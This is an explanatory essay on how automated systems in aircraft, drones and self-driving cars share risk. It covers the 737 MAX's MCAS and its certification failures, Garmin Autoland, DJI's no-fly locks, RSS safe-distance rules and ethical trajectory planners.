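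According to Defence Blog, pilots can override Auto GCAS, but the system works without any action from an unconscious pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre in May 2016, and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered.

Air Combat Command reported that the Air Force tested the system on 103 flights before introducing it, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. In an undated count, AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Some of those pilots might have recovered unaided, though this is unlikely for those who were unconscious.

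The Air Force had an unusually clear interest in making this system work well, because it employs the pilots and pays for the aircraft. Air Combat Command cites a researcher's estimate that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Airliners have different economics and much less need to fly fast near the ground. In 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans for such a system.

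### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The fullest account of the plane's design choices is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Their judgements are severe, but they rest on internal emails and interviews with the people involved.

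The 737 sits low to the ground, so its new, larger engines did not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance decrease, although the rules require a smooth response. Small vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing decided to use software.

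MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, operated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators. The pilot's column moves only the elevators, and the stabiliser can overpower them if it moves far enough.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides with each flight. If that sensor falsely read high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the reading stayed high after the pilot had corrected the trim, MCAS could push the nose down again.

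These sensors were known to be vulnerable, including to damage from birds and boarding bridges. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

### Who approved which part

MCAS was originally meant for rare manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, where it no longer needed a high load factor to activate, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. The removal of the load factor condition meant that MCAS could act in more ordinary flight.

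No single person seems to have examined that change together with the other choices about MCAS. The committee's documents give this sequence:

| Date | Who | Decision or event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot | Takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff | Plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, Speed Trim |
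| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer | Asks whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misfire |
| 30 March 2016 | Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who led the MAX programme | Approve the stronger version |
| The same day | Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 | Asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the FAA agrees |
| June 2016 | Boeing engineers and pilots | Discuss repeated activation and false sensor data, and decide that neither requires a redesign |
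| December 2016 and January 2017 | The FAA | Hands approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS to Boeing |
| March 2017 | The FAA | Certifies the aircraft |

The engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 was also an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA lets act on its behalf. The FAA relied heavily on these representatives, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The engineer raised the concerns inside the company but did not report them to the FAA, and no specific rule required the engineer to do so.

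Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. A few hours after the approval, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner had, and a jury acquitted him of fraud charges in 2022.

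### What training had to do with it

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer-based course, with no simulator sessions. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. The committee put the possible cost at nearly $400 million, counting the aircraft Southwest had received or ordered and those it had an option to buy. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter.

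The notes of the June 2013 meeting show how this goal affected MCAS. Staff wrote that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep the name internally but describe the function to outsiders as part of Speed Trim, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing also dropped an early idea for a warning light to tell pilots when MCAS had failed.

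Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had disclosed the function by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. Boeing's July 2014 presentation to Southwest gives this some support, since it included two slides about MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the shorter manual as a way to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary information.

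But the slides described the weaker version. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans after the redesign. In its view, separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to recognise what the system could do. Teal said he did not recall MCAS threatening the training goal, although he had listed MCAS among the risks in a May 2013 email.

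The promise of minimal training in Southwest's contract gave Boeing's staff a reason to avoid anything that would draw attention to MCAS, including a warning light or a page in the manual, either of which might have helped a pilot. The contract did not specify how MCAS should work, and the function could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew facing a false activation would treat it as runaway trim, a known fault in which the stabiliser's motor starts running by itself. Pilots learn to stop it by cutting power to the motor with two switches. FAA guidance assumed they would do this within about four seconds.

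On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor that read too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down while the crew struggled to hold it up. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they flew on to Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser problem or the use of the switches.

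The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered it repeatedly but never cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people aboard.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the function to operators on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

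On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. Ethiopian investigators' early findings indicate that the crew cut power to the electric trim, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

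After the first crash, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called it a "one off" and attributed it to poor performance by the pilots. The crews' decisions did matter, as the flight from Denpasar shows. Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and gaps in the maintenance log, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

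Still, little evidence supported the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. A false sensor reading also set off stall, airspeed and altitude warnings simultaneously, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with them all together. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two unopposed activations.

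The MAX crews had working switches that could have disabled the function, but they had to identify the fault before the aircraft was too fast to trim by hand. Nobody had told them that the function existed. The crew of Qantas flight 72, by contrast, could not overpower a protection that acted on false data.

### What the redesign and the 2020 law changed

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after the changes listed in the last column of this table. The first column describes a version of MCAS that Boeing had already built for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft.

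| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One at a time, with no repeats | Repeated | One for each period of high angle of attack |
| Reach | Limited | Up to 2.5° each time | Limited in total, so that the column can counter it |
| How the pilot overcomes it | Pull back | Cut power to the stabiliser motor | Pull back, or cut the power |

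Boeing therefore knew how to build a gentler MCAS before either crash. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses that small changes were enough to make a false activation harmless. If the two sensors disagree, the computers now switch off both Speed Trim and MCAS, since the aircraft can fly without them.

Suppose each sensor falsely reads high on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will misfire that often. If the system requires both sensors to agree, and they fail independently, it will misfire on one flight in 10 billion. MCAS will then be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000 because the sensors disagree, which is clearly acceptable for a function the aircraft can do without. A shared cause, such as ice on both sensors, would make misfires more common than one in 10 billion flights.

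The FAA also required a working alert for disagreement between the sensors. Boeing had certified the alert as standard equipment, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure it did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Aviation Today (2020) lists further requirements, including changes to the stabiliser's wiring and a test flight for each aircraft before it carried passengers again. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported that airlines had to get new training programmes approved. Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020, giving up its aim of avoiding that training, which had influenced much of the design.

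More people reviewed the second version than the first. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes an advisory board with members from NASA, the Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA, none of whom had worked on the original certification. The board reviewed each proposed change, and the FAA addressed its return-to-service recommendations before lifting the grounding.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. This requirement would have covered MCAS regardless of what Boeing called it. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also gives the agency a say over which company employees act for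 it and allows penalties for pressuring them. However, the law kept delegation, so manufacturers' employees still approve much of the work.

In 2022 Congress exempted two later MAX versions from a requirement for modern crew alerts, on the condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

### An aircraft that lands without its pilot

Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that an alert pilot would correct its mistakes. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved for small aircraft in 2020, is designed for emergencies in which nobody aboard can fly the plane.

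A passenger can start the automatic landing system by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. The software compares the airports within reach, taking account of fuel, weather, terrain, wind and runway length. On the way, it broadcasts by radio what the aircraft will do so that controllers can clear other traffic. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes and stops the engines. A pilot able to take over can cancel the system with the autopilot disconnect button.

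Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine. The operator's chief executive said the system activated by itself when the cabin pressure fell below a safe level (Daleo, *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*). It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

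Early reports and the system's automatic radio calls said that the pilots were incapacitated. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports that the operator corrected this. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and then decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The landing is good evidence that the system can complete an emergency flight, but weaker evidence about pilot incapacitation, the case Autoland was designed for, because two capable people were watching and could have intervened.

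The designers of Autoland and Auto GCAS chose different defaults. Auto GCAS, the F-16's software, waits until almost the last moment and does nothing in uncertain cases. Autoland takes over when the cabin loses pressure, while the crew may still be able to fly, because they may soon pass out. A pilot short of oxygen often doesn't notice the danger, so waiting for proof could take too long. A false alarm does much less harm here than in a dogfight, provided that the pilots can cancel it, though it obliges controllers and other aircraft to make way.

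Regulators have been more cautious about relying on automation in airliners. EASA examined proposals to let one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A system that replaces the second pilot on every flight has to match a trained colleague, which is a higher standard than for an Autoland that takes over from a sick pilot and only has to be better than no pilot at all. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed standards for artificial intelligence in aviation, covering software that assists people or works alongside them.

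### Where a drone comes down

A small drone has no pilot aboard, so somebody must decide beforehand what it does when the radio link fails. On many consumer models, the manufacturer lets the user choose between returning home, hovering and landing. The user also sets the height for the return flight, and a drone sent home at 30 metres may hit a 40-metre building. Many models land automatically when the battery is nearly empty, and the user can steer the drone as it descends but cannot cancel the landing.

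European rules divide the responsibility by risk. Low-risk flights belong to the "open" category and need no prior authorisation. Manufacturers of several classes of drone sold for these flights must provide a reliable way either to recover a lost link or to end the flight with less danger to others. The rules don't specify whether the drone should return, hover or land.

Riskier flights usually need an authorisation, and the operator has to plan for failures. Under the standard European method for assessing these flights, the operator marks out the area where the drone will fly, a second area for handling problems, and a buffer in case the drone comes down outside both. A simple rule makes the buffer at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs a buffer of at least 100 metres.

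Some operations also need a flight termination system, which might cut the motors or release a parachute before the drone can leave the area. Termination sacrifices the drone and accepts a small risk to anyone beneath it in order to protect more people further away. The operator chooses that trade-off when drawing the boundaries, and the authority reviews it before the flight. Deciding who faces the danger this way is more open than setting a weight inside a planner, although the people living beneath the buffer may never hear of it.

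In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small commercial drones require the remote pilot to ensure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard to others if it goes out of control for any reason, but they do not prescribe a return-to-home function. The rules are more specific about flights over people. One category of drone must not be able to cause a worse injury than a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. Another category has a limit of 25 foot-pounds but tighter restrictions on where it can fly.

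In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would put more responsibility on the operating company and less on an individual pilot, since one person may be supervising several highly automated drones. Manufacturers would have to declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards. In an emergency, more would then depend on what the manufacturer and the company had arranged beforehand, and less on the decisions of the person on duty.

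### DJI removes its no-fly locks

For years the Chinese manufacturer DJI went further than US law required. Its software stopped drones from entering or taking off in certain areas, such as those around major airports, unless the user unlocked the area first. In January 2025 DJI replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and replaced its own map of restricted zones with FAA data.

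DJI argued that operators are responsible for their flights and that the change matched the regulators' own approach. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe and said it had seen no evidence of greater risk there. European rules require many drones to warn pilots about restricted airspace, but generally do not require them to block entry. A lock can also hinder legitimate work, for example when a fire service needs to fly near an airport and is waiting for a company's permission.

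Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was considerable evidence that the locks had made aviation safer. The timing sharpened the criticism, because only days earlier a drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. It is unclear whether the old locks would have prevented that collision, because temporary restrictions around a fire change quickly and a manufacturer's map may not include them in time.

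A warning helps a careful pilot who has missed a restriction, but it won't stop one who intends to ignore it. DJI's locks could stop both, although no voter or regulator had asked for them. When DJI removed the locks, it left pilots to decide whether to obey the restrictions and the state to enforce them. People in nearby aircraft had benefited from the locks but had no say in DJI's decisions to add or remove them.

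## From rare dilemmas to the sharing of everyday risk, 2016 to 2026

From about 2016, philosophers and engineers increasingly described self-driving cars as imposing small extra risks on people without anyone having picked a victim. They thought the debate had dwelt too long on crashes like the one at Millar's tunnel and neglected ordinary driving, where software constantly determines how closely a car passes a cyclist or how fast it approaches a crossing. A drone operator who draws a buffer around a flight area similarly imposes a small extra risk on the people living inside it.

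### Why many researchers left the trolley problem

The tunnel is a variant of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. In Foot's case, a trolley's brakes fail, and its driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Keeling (2019) defends such cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, after setting out the objections to them.

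One objection to trolley cases is that they treat the outcome of each choice as certain. In real traffic the pedestrian may jump clear, or the oncoming lorry may brake in time, so the software must work with probabilities. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, doubted that a car could get into a real dilemma and still have a choice. A car going slowly enough to choose can probably avoid the dilemma, while a faster one probably lacks the control to decide whom it hits. A third group of critics, Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, cared most about preventing harm. They expected cars to become much better at this, but thought trolley dilemmas were very unlikely to help.

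Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from tyre physics that, given how little the car can know at such a moment, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip. If that grip allows 8 m/s² in total, a car turning at 5 m/s² has only $\sqrt{8^2-5^2} \approx 6.2$ m/s² left for braking. From 54 km/h, with 12 metres to go, a car that brakes straight hits whatever is ahead at about 21 km/h. A car that swerves reaches whatever is at the roadside at about 31 km/h, with more than twice the energy.

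"Always" seems logically too strong to me, since a slow crash into five people can do more harm than a faster crash into one. Davnall's conclusion depends on the car lacking the information to tell these cases apart, and better sensors will weaken that premise.

Keeling answers the point about rarity with an analogy. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still describes how many real gases behave. In the same way, an imaginary crash can isolate one morally relevant feature that also occurs in messier crashes. On uncertainty, Keeling starts from the standard rule for risky decisions, which is to choose the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

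$$\max_a \sum_i p_i \, u(x_{a,i})$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each possible state of the world, and $u$ is the value of the action's outcome in that state. Better sensors improve the estimates of $p_i$, but somebody still has to decide what $u$ measures. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist, and would have to do so if only total harm mattered. Most people would presumably let it brake instead, which suggests that causing a death counts differently from failing to prevent one.

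The reply about uncertainty succeeds, because a planner that works with probabilities requires value judgements as much as one that works with certainties. The gas analogy is weaker, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has a comparable measurement for intuitions about imaginary crashes. In the surveys on whether a car should ignore age, the wording of the question seemed to change the answers.

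Researchers still use trolley cases to probe moral reasoning. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. They gave each expert two trolley cases, then varied the details to find out which principles would make the experts change their judgment.

### Ordinary driving also shares out danger

Designers of autonomous vehicles still face a moral choice when they set the trolley problem aside. Krügel and Uhl point out that cars constantly redistribute risk in everyday traffic, and that a simple policy such as "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid the question of who should bear it.

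Suppose a fleet's cars pass a certain kind of crossing 100 million times a year, and slowing from 50 to 40 km/h over the last 100 metres would prevent ten injuries to pedestrians. Each passenger would lose 1.8 seconds, too little to notice, and no single trip would involve a dilemma. Across the fleet, the delays would add up to 50,000 hours, so whoever sets the approach speed is deciding whether preventing one injury justifies taking 5,000 hours of passengers' time.

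Koopman and Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a technology can lower overall risk while transferring some of it to particular people. If automated cars cut road deaths in a city from 100 to 80 a year, but pedestrian deaths rose from 40 to 50, the cars would be safer than human drivers overall, yet pedestrians would have good reason to object.

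Writing in *Smithsonian Magazine*, Himmelreich concluded that a city or society has to agree on answers to questions such as how its traffic system should balance safety against speed, because they concern everyone in it. A philosopher can't settle them by judging a single crash.

### Mobileye's rule for a safe distance

Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver assistance and automated driving, proposed that society should agree on a few numbers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the company's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop another from steering into it, and the only sure way to avoid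 being hemmed in is not to drive.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a provable rule partly because test driving provides so little evidence of safety. People cause roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers thought the public would expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing this at 30 miles an hour would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts how people react to one driving style may fail to predict how they react to another.

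RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not assume that others will give way, even if you have the right of way.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the model imagines the worst case it considers reasonable. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The car behind speeds up during its response time and only then begins to brake. The smallest safe gap is

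$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to $a$ during that time and must then brake by at least $b_r$. The front car will brake by at most $b_f$.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a 1-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 21.5 metres in that second, reaches 23 m/s, and needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The initial gap must therefore be $21.5 + 66.1 - 25 \approx 63$ metres.

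Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Smallest gap | Time between the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 63 m | 3.1 s |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 m | 2.0 s |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m | 3.4 s |
| The front car may stop instantly | 88 m | 4.4 s |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake at $b_r$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. When two cars drive towards each other, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applied formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a design meets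 its specification, to both situations.

### Who picks the braking rate

A proof cannot establish whether 8 m/s² is the right assumption for how hard the car ahead can brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, its stopping distance is five metres shorter. A car following at the 63-metre minimum would then hit it at about 23 km/h in the worst case.

With cars 4.5 metres long, one lane could carry about 1,070 cars an hour at a gap of 63 metres and 1,600 at 41 metres, so the longer gap delays other drivers. The shorter gap works only if the car brakes at 6 m/s² when necessary. Its passengers would feel braking that hard, and the driver behind might not be able to match it.

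Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. They could differ between people and machines and between dry and icy roads. Companies rarely ask the state to fix numbers inside their products, but Mobileye had something to gain, because under an official value a manufacturer could show after a crash that its car had kept the approved distance and was therefore not responsible.

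In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 2846. The standard specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, but it does not impose numerical values for those assumptions. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and still keep different distances from the vehicle ahead.

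RSS also takes little account of who would be hurt. Its formula includes speeds and braking rates but not masses or injuries, so it sets the same gap behind a motorcycle as behind a lorry moving in the same way, even though a rider hit from behind would suffer much more than a lorry driver.

### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published in its final form in 2023, includes that difference in its calculation. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

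The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will go. For the harm, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a formula to American crash records. It depends on the area of impact, on whether the person has a vehicle around them, and on the effective speed of the collision:

$$\Delta v = \frac{M}{m+M}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the person, including any vehicle around them, $M$ is the mass of the other party, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed, which depends on how fast and in which direction each is moving. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the formula gives 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

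Five principles then determine which path the car takes:

| Principle | How it enters the calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Least total risk | $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users |
| Equality | $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two of them |
| Care for the worst off | $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | $J_R$ discounts some of the risk to people who helped to create it |
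| A ceiling on risk | The planner rejects any path above a maximum risk if a permitted path exists |

The ceiling acts as a hard limit while the car still has an acceptable option. It could stop a car from overtaking a cyclist, for example, when staying behind is safe. The planner combines the other principles in a cost function:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

When no permitted path remains, it drops its usual penalties for discomfort and lost time and considers only risk.

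The principles can conflict. Suppose a car is near a cyclist, nobody has broken a rule, and the greatest possible harm is the same on all three available paths:

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | $J_B$ | $J_E$ | Sum with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.050 |

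Path A has the lowest total risk, but the equality term makes the planner choose B, which halves the cyclist's risk but exposes the passenger to some. Many people would approve of that choice. However, C also scores better than A, even though it leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged and adds risk for the passenger, so the planner would choose C if B were blocked. Under these formulas, the planner can favour a path that adds risk for one person without reducing anyone else's whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues' tests met this condition because they gave all the principles equal weight.

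Philosophers call this problem levelling down. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner on related grounds. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles could directly conflict.

The responsibility principle is the most contentious. The planner calculates the area that each person could reach while obeying traffic rules. It treats someone who would be hit outside that area as partly responsible and gives their risk less weight, though never zero. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They acknowledge that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. It would also have trouble with the child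 at Millar's tunnel, who is in the road unlawfully but whom few people would blame.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from cities, country roads and motorways. Some scenes were recorded from real traffic, and people designed others to be dangerous. The researchers compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they focused on the 100 highest values for each group.

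| Road users | Highest risks under the ethical planner | Harm in simulated crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the automated car | Similar to the selfish planner | Broadly the same pattern |
| Everyone else | Clearly lower than with the selfish planner | Similar to the selfish planner |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Clearly lower than with the selfish planner, but still high because a crash hurts them more | Broadly the same pattern |

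Both planners that considered risk were safer for every group than the one that ignored it. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one put the car at somewhat more risk, but it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by a larger amount.

The harm results are less convincing than the risk results because few crashes occurred and the benefit to other road users as a whole largely disappeared. The simulated traffic also did not react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility principle and can't show whether it would make pedestrians more careful.

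Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a social consensus on the final weights and the maximum risk, rather than proposing them themselves. They thought that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different values. Letting individuals choose would bring back the personal ethics setting, now for everyday driving, and people would again be tempted to favour themselves.

### Later work on whose risk counts

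By 2026 the 2023 planner looked like an early attempt. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticised it for calculating risk only from the car's point of view. They also said it ignored differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula takes each party's mass into account. Their stronger criticism is that the planner ignored how well other drivers can predict what the car will do.

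In one simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car had to merge between other vehicles. It accelerated into a narrow gap when they assumed that the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and used a larger gap further back when they assumed greater uncertainty. Considering other people's risk therefore does not always make a car overly cautious. But they set the uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating what other drivers expect are still at an early stage.

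They also found that a purely altruistic car, which considered only the risk to others, took on so much risk itself that the combined risk was higher than with either a selfish car or one that averaged its own risk and the risk to others. They observed that vehicle designers are currently responsible for most of the work of balancing these risks.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied similar principles to software that learns by trial and error, using the "ethical" and "selfish" modes described earlier. They trained it on 1,300 scenes from recordings of American traffic and tested it on 75 others. The software receives rewards for good driving, while a separate limit caps the risk it may create. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

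| Training goal | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewards only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Considering risk at all brought the largest improvement. Even the selfish version was much safer for others, probably because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. However, the first row comes from a simpler learning method. When Li and Okhrin added a risk penalty to that method, the risk to others fell to about 0.16 in either mode.

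The ethical version was also safer for the car itself in this test, which could ease worries about selling such cars. But with the loosest limit, the selfish version protected the car slightly better, and the results varied widely from scene to scene.

### Where values enter a learned system

Nobody specified how much room Li and Okhrin's software should give a cyclist. On a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, the version with ordinary rewards tried to squeeze past one, while the ethical version stayed behind. The people who trained the software still made many choices. The ordinary rewards gave it 25 points for reaching its destination and deducted 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. Some versions also had a separate limit on risk, which partly corrected for these equal penalties.

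Li and Okhrin also chose to make the software revisit informative dangerous moments more often during training, because such moments were so rare that it barely learned from them. Without this step, it did not learn to stay within the limit. Programming an ethical goal did not guarantee ethical driving. In a version without memory of earlier moments, the ethical mode created more risk for others than the selfish mode (0.213 against 0.158).

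Their software still has separate parts, and it assumes that another program has correctly identified everything on the road. An end-to-end system replaces most of this structure with one neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Engineers often start by training it to imitate recorded human driving.

Suppose 70% of the drivers in the recordings leave cyclists 1 metre of room and 30% leave 1.5 metres, in scenes the network can't tell apart. If the training penalises the square of each error, the best imitation is the average:

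$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.15 \text{ metres}$$

If an engineer deletes half of the close passes as bad driving, the figure rises to 1.23 metres, and if all of them are deleted, it rises to 1.5 metres. By cleaning the data, the engineer has chosen how much room cyclists get without anyone writing a rule about it, and may have been thinking about data quality rather than cyclists. Real networks don't always learn the exact average.

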